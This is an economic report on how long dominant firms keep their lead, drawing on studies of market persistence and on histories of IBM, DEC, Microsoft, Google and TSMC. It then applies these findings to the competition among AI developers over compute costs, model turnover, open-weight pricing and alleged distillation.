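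Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, compared real markets with what chance alone would produce. In this benchmark, the gap between the leader and the runner-up follows a random walk, so it is as likely to widen as to narrow each year, whatever its size. Leads in a random walk last surprisingly long. Suppose two equally good firms had the same market share in 1980 and only luck changed their shares afterwards. The firm ahead in 1990 would have a one in two chance of staying ahead throughout the next decade. If the firms had instead been level in 1900, the firm ahead in 1950 would have the same chance of staying ahead until 2000.

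Sutton studied 45 Japanese manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1999, including beer, cars, cash registers and photocopiers. He chose Japan partly because mergers there were rare. He found that a firm's share fluctuates more as it grows, but less than proportionally. In percentage points, the yearly changes of a firm with 40% of the market are about twice as large as those of a firm with 10%. Taking the square root of each share removes this difference, so Sutton could measure every lead on the same scale:

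gap = (√m₁ − √m₂) ÷ (√2 × σ)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the market shares of the leader and the runner-up, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly change in √m in that industry. If the shares are 36% and 25% and σ is 0.25, the gap is about 2.8, so the runner-up trails by about 2.8 times a typical year's movement.

Sutton then simulated how many runners-up would overtake their leaders by chance, and compared this with what happened.

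| Years from the start | Leaders overtaken, out of 45 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 |

Leaders lasted slightly longer than chance predicts, but the evidence is weak. The leader changed in 11 of the 45 industries within 15 years, and chance alone could easily have produced any number from 9 to 19. The timing is more informative, with nine of the changes coming in the first five years. Runners-up overtook only two of the other 36 leaders in the following decade. No firm that newly entered the data overtook a leader in any of the industries.

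Sutton did not think one mechanism explained these results. Japanese margarine makers constantly introduced new varieties, but their shares hardly moved because competitors copied every success. Beer companies competed for years by introducing new bottles and cans, with little effect. Then Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, launched a dry beer. Its rivals responded slowly, and Asahi rose to second place. Sutton doubted that an outside economist could have predicted from the industry's features which of these campaigns would work.

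These figures conflict less with IBM's history than they seem to, because Sutton's markets have fixed boundaries. His list includes typewriters, fountain pens and black-and-white film, so a company could have remained the leading typewriter maker until 1999 while its customers switched to computers. By the same measure, IBM has never lost its lead in mainframes.

### Estimates from other markets

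*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) recorded the leading brand in 125 product categories in seven years between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half the leaders to lose their place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and type of product. If the risk were the same every year, about 1% to 6% of leaders would lose the lead each year. Brands of food and household supplies kept the lead longer than average, while brands of clothing and durable goods lost it sooner. Few brands that lost the lead regained it.

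*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2007) found that leaders of Japanese manufacturing industries kept their positions for 20 years on average, not counting any years before 1975. Leaders lasted longer in industries that needed a lot of capital, and lost their positions sooner in industries that spent heavily on research or faced strong competition from imports. Advanced chipmaking needs a lot of both capital and research, so it is hard to say which result applies to a firm like Intel.

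Researchers disagree about whether market leaders have become less likely to be displaced. Golder, Irwin and Mitra found that leading brands lost their places faster in recent periods than in earlier ones. In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) found that an American firm's risk of dropping out of the top four in its industry by sales rose for several decades after 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. Michel, who summarized their research, attributes much of the fall to heavy investment in software and research by firms that were already dominant.

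The two studies measure different things, since a brand can lose first place while its owner stays in the top four, and one company may own several competing brands. Golder, Irwin and Mitra also compared periods over most of a century, while Bessen and colleagues identified a change that began around 2000. The study by Bessen and colleagues is probably the better guide for large technology firms, but it has the same limitation as Sutton's, because a firm can stay among the four largest in an industry that has become less important.

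### Do leaders miss the next big product?

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tested the common belief that incumbents rarely introduce important new products. If so, many of them should lose their positions when such products arrive. The study covered household durables and office products introduced since 1850. Chandy and Tellis listed important innovations in categories that sold more than a million units in 1994. Three experts then rated how new each innovation's technology was and how much it improved on the previous product. Of the 64 innovations with reliable records, 53 counted as radical. Chandy and Tellis then checked whether the first firm to sell each one had also sold the product it replaced.

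Incumbents introduced 47% of the radical products overall, but only 27% before the Second World War and 74% after it. The later figure is based on only about 23 innovations, so it is imprecise, but the change is large. The paper's proposed explanation is that modern technology had become too complex for many small firms, and that large companies had learned to divide themselves into more independent units. The Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko, for example, had two divisions competing to develop new watches, and it brought out the first quartz watch with hands in 1969.

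This doesn't show that market leaders are safe, because Chandy and Tellis counted any firm that had sold the older product as an incumbent, not only the leader. For example, Hamilton, an established American company, introduced the first digital quartz watch, while another incumbent, a leading Swiss maker of mechanical watches, moved to quartz late and was much weaker by then. A firm can also be the first to sell a product without winning the market.

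### Markets that have not settled

Most of these studies begin when a market already has a clear leader. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, modelled what happens before then. Many small firms enter a new industry with high costs, and each has some chance of discovering how to produce cheaply on a large scale. For the last small firm left in the industry, the value of staying is

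value = (yearly profit + λ × value of a large firm) ÷ (r + λ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which small firms make the discovery and r is the interest rate. Suppose a small firm loses $10 million a year, λ and r are both 5%, and a large firm is worth $400 million. Staying is then worth $100 million, so the firm accepts the losses. If other firms have already grown large and the next place is worth only $150 million, staying is worth minus $25 million and the firm leaves. This is how an industry with many firms can quickly become one with a few.

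The American car industry followed this path. Many firms entered over about two decades, most then left, and by the Second World War a few dominated. Beraja and Buera compared it with 155 American digital and AI industries, using data on firms that had received venture capital. In almost all of these industries, the number of active firms had peaked only recently, so they appeared to be at an early stage. Large firms in the typical industry were about 40 times the size of small ones, compared with 33 times for carmakers at their peak. The comparison is rough, because carmakers are measured by cars sold and the other firms by number of employees, which the data give only in broad bands.

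Beraja and Buera's model cannot be used to estimate how long a leader lasts, because its large firms never leave and all have the same costs, so none of them is the leader. It is useful mainly as a warning to consider when a firm leads, because a firm that leads while dozens of others are still trying to grow is in a weaker position than one that leads after most of them have gone.

### DEC and Microsoft

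DEC's PDP-8, introduced in 1965, was the first minicomputer to sell in large numbers. By the late 1980s DEC was second only to IBM among computer makers and had more than 120,000 employees. Workstations and networks of PCs then took customers from both DEC and IBM. In 1989 DEC introduced a mainframe, just before demand for mainframes collapsed. Its Alpha processor of 1992 was one of the fastest in the world, but customers had to convert their programs to run on it, and they could convert them to run on cheaper machines instead.

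DEC lost billions of dollars in the early 1990s, and Compaq bought it in 1998 for $9.6 billion. DEC may have had less time to adapt than IBM because it had built its business on selling to scientists and engineers, who moved to new machines sooner than banks and insurers did.

Microsoft recovered from several defeats. In the mid-1990s, Netscape, a small company, sold the leading web browser, and Microsoft feared that programs would soon run on the web instead of on Windows. It created a separate engineering group for the internet, which grew to more than 4,000 people, and included its own browser with Windows at no extra charge. By about 1999, Microsoft's browser was more popular than Netscape's. Bresnahan and colleagues thought Microsoft had repeated IBM's experience with the PC, because it put the group back into the existing organization and gave up profitable opportunities on the internet.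 Windows stayed dominant on PCs, but other companies built the large web businesses, including Google's in search. Microsoft's own search engine, called Bing since 2009, remains far behind Google's.

Phones gave Microsoft a second chance to regain control. Evans pointed out that it had been developing software for small devices since 1996 and already had several smartphones on the market when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Nokia, Palm and RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, also led in early smartphones and failed. They had no antitrust problems like the US case over Microsoft's browser, which ended in 2001 and which some people blame for making Microsoft too timid. All four companies had designed their systems for the slow networks and weak processors of the years around 2000, and each needed to start again. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off nearly all its value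 a year later.

Microsoft then stopped trying to make everything depend on Windows. It expanded Azure, which rents out computing power over the internet and runs competitors' software as well as Microsoft's. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* argues that Microsoft, unlike Intel, accepted that it had lost in phones and built a business that left it well placed for AI. Langlois's list ranked Microsoft second to Apple in market value, at $2.82 trillion. But it shares the cloud market with Amazon and Google, and no longer sets the industry's direction as it did in the 1990s.

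### Google and TSMC

Google has led internet search since the early 2000s, and it kept that lead when people moved from PCs to phones. It gave its Android software to phone manufacturers for free because it earned money from searches. Evans thought Microsoft would have needed to do the same, but Microsoft made its money by charging for Windows. Google also spent $26.3 billion in 2021 on agreements that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. In 2024 a US court ruled that such agreements had illegally protected its monopoly. Part of Google's lead may therefore be due to these payments rather than a better product.

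TSMC has been the largest contract chipmaker since it helped create that business in 1987, although it has led Intel in the most advanced processes only since about 2018. New products, from smartphones to AI systems, have strengthened its position because it makes chips for whoever invents them. A different way of making chips or a war over Taiwan could still displace it, but a change in what its customers design is less of a threat.

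### How ten reigns ended

The table gives approximate dates. A reign starts when the firm clearly leads its market and ends when a rival overtakes it or most new spending moves to another kind of product.

| Firm and market | Reign | What displaced it | What became of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, business computing | 1964-1991, 27 years | PCs and servers (new kind) | Moved into services and software |
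| DEC, minicomputers | 1965-1990, 25 years | Workstations and PCs (new kind) | Compaq bought it in 1998 |
| IBM, personal computers | 1983-1987, 4 years | Clones (same kind) | Sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005 |
| Microsoft, computing platforms | 1990-2010, 20 years | The web and smartphones (new kind) | Grew again through cloud computing |
| Microsoft, web browsers | 1999-2012, 13 years | Google Chrome (same kind) | Now builds its browser on Google's code |
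| Nokia, mobile phones | 1998-2012, 14 years | iPhone and Android (new kind) | Sold its phones, now makes network equipment |
| Intel, chip manufacturing | 1993-2018, 25 years | TSMC (same kind) | Still trying to catch up |
| Intel, data-centre chips | 2003-2023, 20 years | Nvidia's graphics chips (new kind) | Sales growing again in 2026 |
| Google, search | Early 2000s to now | Not displaced | Still leads |
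| TSMC, foundry | 1987 to now | Not displaced | Still leads |

The eight completed reigns lasted from 4 to 27 years, with a median of 20. This matches Kato and Honjo's average, but the match is weak evidence because the list includes firms that people remember and several of the dates could be off by a few years. Leaving out Google and TSMC, whose reigns have already lasted more than 20 years, would make reigns look shorter than they are. None of the displaced firms has regained the same market, which agrees with what Golder, Irwin and Mitra found for brands, but only DEC disappeared.

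New kinds of product ended five of the eight periods of dominance, and rivals offering the same kind of product ended the other three. In two of those three, customers could switch without giving up what they already had, because clones ran the IBM PC's software and Chrome opened the same web pages as Microsoft's browser. These were also the two shortest periods. The third, Intel's manufacturing lead, lasted much longer, and TSMC took it only after Intel's process had failed. Where customers had a lot to lose by switching, as with mainframes, minicomputers and Windows, no rival offering the same kind of product overtook the leader.

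## What advantages does scale give the leading AI developers, and how long have their leads lasted?

The dominant computing firms of the past typically kept their positions for about 20 years. No AI developer has had time to match that, because the race to sell large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code, began in earnest only in November 2022, when OpenAI released its ChatGPT chatbot. OpenAI led at first, and Google, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have since competed with it. These firms have some of the advantages that once protected IBM and Intel, most obviously economies of scale.

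### High fixed costs, low running costs

A developer spends a great deal to create a model and very little each time someone uses it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described the largest cost as pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning the model for particular uses costs much less. Inference, the work of running the finished model to answer requests, costs little per request. The average cost is therefore

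average cost = F ÷ Q + c

where F is the cost of developing the model, Q is how much customers use it, and c is the cost of running it for one unit of use. Developers measure use in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually quote prices per million tokens.

Korinek and Vipra cited estimates that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending on such models was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a similar project would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. Anthropic's accounts suggest spending of the same order. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covered the first half of the year. If half of that expense went on developing models, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion on development in six months.

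Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run, and one firm sells ten times as many tokens as another.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Sales, in units of a million tokens | 4 billion | 400 million |
| Development cost per unit | $1 | $10 |
| Running cost per unit | $1 | $1 |
| Average cost per unit | $2 | $11 |

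At a price of $3, the large firm earns $4 billion and the small one loses $3.2 billion. If total use grew tenfold and development still cost $4 billion, their average costs would fall to $1.10 and $2, and both would make money.

The number of firms that can survive therefore depends on whether development costs or the market grows faster. Suppose customers pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. That would support five developers spending $4 billion each on development. If development costs tripled to $12 billion each while the $20 billion doubled to $40 billion, only three developers could cover their costs. Korinek and Vipra thought rising costs were pushing the industry towards fewer firms, but could not say whether the market would grow fast enough to offset this.

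A market with few firms can still have low prices. The money a developer has spent on building a model is gone whatever price it then charges. If two firms with equally good models both charge $3, either can take the other's customers by charging $2.90 and still earn $1.90 on each unit after running costs. The other firm responds with a lower price, and this can continue until both charge little more than $1 and neither recovers its $4 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the industry was close to it in November 2024, when many observers believed that prices barely covered running costs.

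Anthropic has since done better than that. Tully's article on the company's IPO prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), reported revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Two quarters earlier, Anthropic had earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. Customers evidently did not regard other firms' models as perfect substitutes. OpenAI's 2025 results were much worse, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

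Customers have gained from the competition. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, calculated in its 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that the price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, after adjusting for quality. But customers' total bills may rise, because AI agents use many more tokens for each task than chatbots do.

### Which advantages are strongest?

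The need for compute is probably the strongest barrier to small firms. The OECD put capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $400 billion in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Developers have found "scaling laws", regular patterns in how a model's performance improves with the compute used to train it. These make it easier for a rich firm to justify a large investment, because it can roughly predict how much performance will improve.

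But several firms are rich enough to compete. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third in a widely used comparison. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. Compute gives the leading firms a much larger advantage over everyone else than over one another.

A developer can also rent its compute. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, but spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026. It gets most of its compute from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft under long contracts, 70% of which, by value, it cannot cancel. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put its total purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure,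 with about half due by the end of 2030. These contracts secure capacity that competitors might want, but Anthropic must pay for it even if customers leave. IBM had a similar problem in the early 1990s, when a small fall in revenue led to losses because its fixed costs were large.

User data gives AI developers a weaker advantage than it gives search engines. A developer can use its customers' conversations to improve its next model, which then attracts more customers. Korinek and Vipra thought this loop was real but not the main source of better models. User data may even help a firm that is behind. If each doubling of data brings the same improvement, a developer with 1 million useful conversations gains as much from another million as one with 10 million gains from another 10 million.

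Data that other firms cannot get may matter more. Google and Meta can train on material from their own services, such as YouTube and Instagram. Public text has also become harder to collect. One study cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs, so a newcomer cannot gather everything that earlier developers gathered freely. It can partly make up for this with text generated by other models, known as synthetic data, but doing so uses more compute.

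Scale helps the leading developers attract skilled researchers, who prefer firms with enough compute for ambitious experiments. A newcomer often has to pay them extra to leave. Training a model also depends on practical judgement that textbooks do not teach, such as how to choose settings or fix irregular data. But researchers take this judgement with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later founded xAI. Large firms can also hire away a smaller firm's staff. In 2024 Microsoft recruited the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI, and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence to its technology.

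Companies whose products people already use have an advantage in distribution. Google has added AI to Gmail and its document editor, and Microsoft has added it to Office, so their customers can try it without looking for a new supplier. But this did not put Google ahead at the start. Korinek and Vipra reported that at the end of 2023, products running on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google had 7%.

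Developers without such products depend on companies that have them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. IBM depended on Microsoft in a similar way, but Anthropic owns the model its customers want and sells it through three competing marketplaces.

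### The argument from complementary assets

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, makes the most systematic case for expecting a few established companies to dominate. It uses the economist David Teece's 1986 theory that an inventor's profit depends on whether competitors can copy the invention and who controls the complementary assets. These assets are everything else a firm needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution or a trusted name. An inventor whose product is easy to copy can lose most of the profit to a company that owns them.

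Azoulay and colleagues thought patents protect AI models poorly, because much AI research is too abstract to patent and the patent office is too slow. Secrecy and know-how protect them better, but only until employees move to other firms. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expected lasting advantages to come from six complementary assets.

| Asset | Why a newcomer would struggle to match it |
|---|---|
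| Compute for training | Larger models need more chips, networks and specialist software |
| Systems for serving users | A popular product can cost more to run than to train |
| Safety and governance | Audits and safeguards are expensive, and regulators may trust firms that already have them |
| Benchmarks | Firms that help design the tests influence what counts as a good model |
| Training data | Large private collections are not for sale to everyone |
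| Learning from users | A firm with more users gets more information to improve its model |

They predicted that the companies with these assets would control the main models, while newcomers would build applications on top, as they do in smartphone app stores. They thought the best hope for avoiding this was that a "rogue" technology giant, and they had Meta in mind, would give its models away to weaken its competitors.

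Their prediction has been right about the number of firms but less accurate about which ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups, and neither is confined to applications. But they reached the top with money and compute from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, so the established companies kept a large part of the complementary assets. A start-up that wants to sell through several clouds can also bargain with the clouds' owners. Anthropic's models were available on Amazon's and Google's clouds before Microsoft's.

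### How long has any developer stayed in front?

OpenAI's early lead was long compared with later ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) plots the highest score over time on a composite test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held first place for about a year. From around April 2024, Anthropic and Google each led briefly, and the lead has changed hands more often since.

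By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra. The best models had also become very similar. One popular ranking asked people to compare two models' answers to the same request, and converted the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is Δ points higher than another's, the chance that people prefer its answer is

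P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model then led Google's by 37 points, which implies a 55% chance that a user would prefer its answer to Google's. A customer who tried both on a few tasks could easily have preferred Google's model.

Most models that took first place on the Artificial Analysis test after April 2024 did so by a small margin. Demirer and colleagues noted one large jump, from OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. It raised the top score by about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but later reasoning models added less.

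The OECD counted a broader group of leaders. Its "economic frontier" includes every model that offers the highest quality available at its price, so a cheap model can qualify without being the best overall. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a place there usually lasted only a few months. Over roughly the same period, from January 2024 to April 2026, the total number of developers rose from 9 to 47. Many of them will never come close to leading, but the OECD's figures make it hard to argue that the early leaders have shut out competitors.

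Usage is better evidence of a lead than test scores, because a model can do well on tests and still be unpopular. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Anthropic's share of all tokens on OpenRouter reached 50% in early 2025, and Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI took a large part of both companies' shares after releasing a fast, cheap model for programmers. Ten models accounted for about 60% of usage that December, and none of them had existed in February.

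However, turnover among models overstates turnover among firms. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the new model took its users mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly affected OpenAI or Google. A company that replaces its own product this quickly takes the old product's sales before a competitor can. IBM was reluctant to do this with RISC computers, but an AI developer has less to lose because its old model will probably be out of date within a year.

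OpenRouter is not typical of the market. Its customers are mostly young technology companies, nearly half of its use is programming, and the service exists to make switching easy. It probably shows how quickly customers switch when almost nothing stops them. A bank that has spent months connecting a model to its records would switch more slowly.

### Why cheap open-weight models have not taken over

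Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so many companies can sell access to the same model. In late 2025, 14 such models each had at least ten providers on OpenRouter. Competition among providers should push prices towards running cost, and on the whole it has. Only a closed model's developer and its chosen partners can sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same test scores.

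Open-weight models' low prices did not win most customers. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggested that tests may not measure some of what makes closed models better, or that customers worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar names. The share fell after August mainly because xAI's closed model was popular, so a closed developer could still win customers back with a fast, cheap model.

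Price may also matter less than it seems. Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour uses $5 of a closed model's tokens each hour. An open-weight model at 50 cents would save $4.50, but three extra minutes spent correcting its mistakes would cancel the saving. For translation, a weaker model may do equally well, so the cheaper one makes sense. On average, programmers on OpenRouter used the most capable models, while people who needed translations used the least capable.

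Most use went to models well below the frontier, even among people who had access to all of them. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7 on the composite test, while 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Having the best model therefore does not give a developer the whole market. Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge for ordinary work, but the leaders earn a premium where mistakes are expensive.

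### Do customers use more than one supplier?

Multihoming, or using several rival suppliers at once, usually weakens a leader because customers can quickly move work to a supplier they already use. Demirer and colleagues studied a similar practice, the use of several AI models, in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Yet most of those companies still did over 90% of their work with a single model, which the paper attributes to their mainly experimenting with the others.

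This measure counts models, not developers. Almost all of Azure's widely used models came from OpenAI during the study, so a company that used only two versions of GPT-4 counted as using several models. The figures therefore overstate multihoming among Azure's customers, but they miss models that those customers bought directly from Anthropic or Google.

A customer that concentrates on one model is not necessarily locked in. If switching is easy, it may use the best model for everything and move all its work when a better one appears. This could explain why shares on OpenRouter changed so abruptly. Loyal customers would look the same in one month's data, so the better test is whether customers switch after a competitor releases a better model.

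Analysts disagree about how hard it is to switch AI providers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, estimated that a lead on tests has a half-life of six to 12 months but argued that switching costs last longer. It estimated that the company had 54% of the market for AI coding among large companies, and judged that Anthropic's Claude Code tool had become part of customers' systems for testing and releasing software. A customer would have to rebuild and recheck those connections to leave. Similar ties kept customers on IBM's mainframes, but those customers had been building on IBM's platform for decades, while Claude Code has existed for less than two years.

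### Revenue and large customers

Revenue changes more slowly than test scores, but the company with the most revenue has also changed. The table gives run rates, which are recent revenue converted to a yearly figure. The figures up to August 2026 come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI. EconoTimes reported the latest figure for Anthropic.

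| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
| July-August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| October-November 2026 | about $50 billion | $81 billion |

OpenAI's latest figure is the least reliable because it comes from an investment newsletter, *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI* (Sharp, 2026), that used a chart made with ChatGPT. If the table's figures are right, Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from 30% to about 62% in eight months or less, then stopped rising.

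Anthropic overtook OpenAI mainly by selling to businesses. According to Tully, 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year by the time of its prospectus, compared with 950 in September 2025. OpenAI started out much stronger with the public, since ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023. The two firms therefore lead in partly different markets, which a single ranking doesn't show.

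Google is harder to classify because its AI unit, Google DeepMind, is part of a much larger company that can fund it from its other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) said that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Google also sells its competitors' models in its cloud, so some of their growth adds to its revenue.

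Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Its quarterly revenue rose almost 150% in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, wondered whether demand for Anthropic's products was nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought customers had disliked several of Anthropic's models and had been impressed by OpenAI's Astra, but expected growth to pick up again.

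If Mowshowitz is right, a few months of weaker models sharply slowed Anthropic's growth, but the company kept first place. Revenue would then protect a leader for a while after it loses its technical lead, as Intel's sales did after TSMC overtook it in chip manufacturing.

### Few firms, or the same firm?

High development costs are a good argument that only a few firms can compete at the frontier of AI, but not that the current leader will stay in front. Suppose four firms can afford to develop frontier models, and each has an equal chance of having the best one in any quarter, regardless of which firm led before. Nobody outside the group ever leads, yet the firm in front at the start of a year has only a one in 64 chance of staying there for the next three quarters.

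There is fairly strong evidence that scale keeps out new developers of closed models. Only ten had appeared on OpenRouter by April 2025, and no new one arrived in the rest of the year, although the number of open-weight developers kept growing. The evidence so far suggests that scale doesn't keep the same firm in the lead, since both the best model and the highest revenue have moved between firms.

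The lead may not keep changing hands so often, though. Korinek and Vipra pointed out that many internet markets began with several years of fierce competition and heavy losses, until most firms gave up and one or two took nearly the whole market. Network effects helped those winners but are weaker in AI, because one person gains little when another starts using ChatGPT. Even so, the cost of each new generation of models could force firms out, and those that remain might stop cutting prices. A leader whose AI speeds up its own research might also pull away from the others, in which case the past few years would be a poor guide to the future.

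If only a few firms can compete, a government can monitor all frontier AI development by watching a short list of developers, without knowing which of them will lead next year. It does need to keep the list current, because a list drawn up in February 2023 would have left out xAI, which was among the top three developers by August 2024.

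## How could a leading AI developer be displaced?

A different company has the best AI model every few months, so losing first place matters less than it did for IBM or Intel. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from April 2026, described OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google became the leader, followed by Anthropic by the spring after its coding tool became popular. A developer would suffer a lasting loss if it dropped out of the small group of firms that can build frontier models, or if it stayed in the group but other firms earned most of the profit.

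### Cheap models from below

The machines that hurt IBM's mainframe business first succeeded with other customers. The closest equivalent in AI is open-weight models, which do best in work that earns the leading developers little. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's handled large amounts of low-value work, while customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic much more for important tasks. A 10% lower price typically went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Customers may still care about price, because expensive models are usually better and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of price and quality. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that, on a test of difficult science questions, open-weight models gave the best results at low and middle prices, but closed models made the fewest mistakes.

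Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training one just as good six months later is cheap. One reason is that each improvement takes far more compute than the last. For example, if a model's error rate falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gets 10% of questions wrong when the leader gets 8% wrong. Training methods also improve, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a follower that waits six months needs about 40% less compute.

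The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have each released an open-weight model that came close to the frontier, R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how investors responded to the two releases.

| Change in share price | After R1 (24-27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15-17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
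| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for OpenAI's closest model, and reported that the compute for training the underlying model had cost about $5.6 million. Investors concluded that developers might need fewer chips, so Nvidia suffered most. Kimi K3 cost more, at $15 per million tokens, and used many tokens. Running all of Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and K3 was less than half as fast as either competitor.

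K3 seems to have hurt Zhipu and MiniMax most because they also sold Chinese open-weight models and had little else to sell. Alibaba makes such models too, but it can profit from them through its cloud and other businesses. Taboga warned against attributing the figures to the releases alone, since companies were reporting earnings in both periods and investors were already selling chip shares in July 2026.

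After R1's release, use of both open-weight and closed models grew quickly, and demand for AI chips did not fall. After K3's release, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. Taboga compared this with the spread of free software in the 1990s, which moved profits towards support, distribution and other services rather than eliminating them.

Open-weight models are therefore more like clones of the IBM PC than like minicomputers. They do the same kind of work as the leaders' models, and customers can often switch to them without changing much else. Clones took most of IBM's PC sales once they matched its machines, but the leading AI developers still have better models for the hardest work. Indirect entry would need a market that the leaders neglect. Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?* mentions one possibility, a future with many kinds of model,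 some running free on people's own devices.

### Distillation

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to give similar answers. At Claude Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, while a leading developer spends billions of dollars.

In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and claimed that it greatly reduced the time and money they needed. The agencies also thought DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure was misleading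 because it left out the true cost of the data.

Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with the dates. They listed the models they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which is built on V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, so neither model can have contributed to the version that frightened investors. The agencies may have meant later updates.

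The evidence about Kimi K3 is also disputed. In July, Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the American claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Two months later, the agencies accused Moonshot in their advisory of using a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output to train K3. Later that month, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

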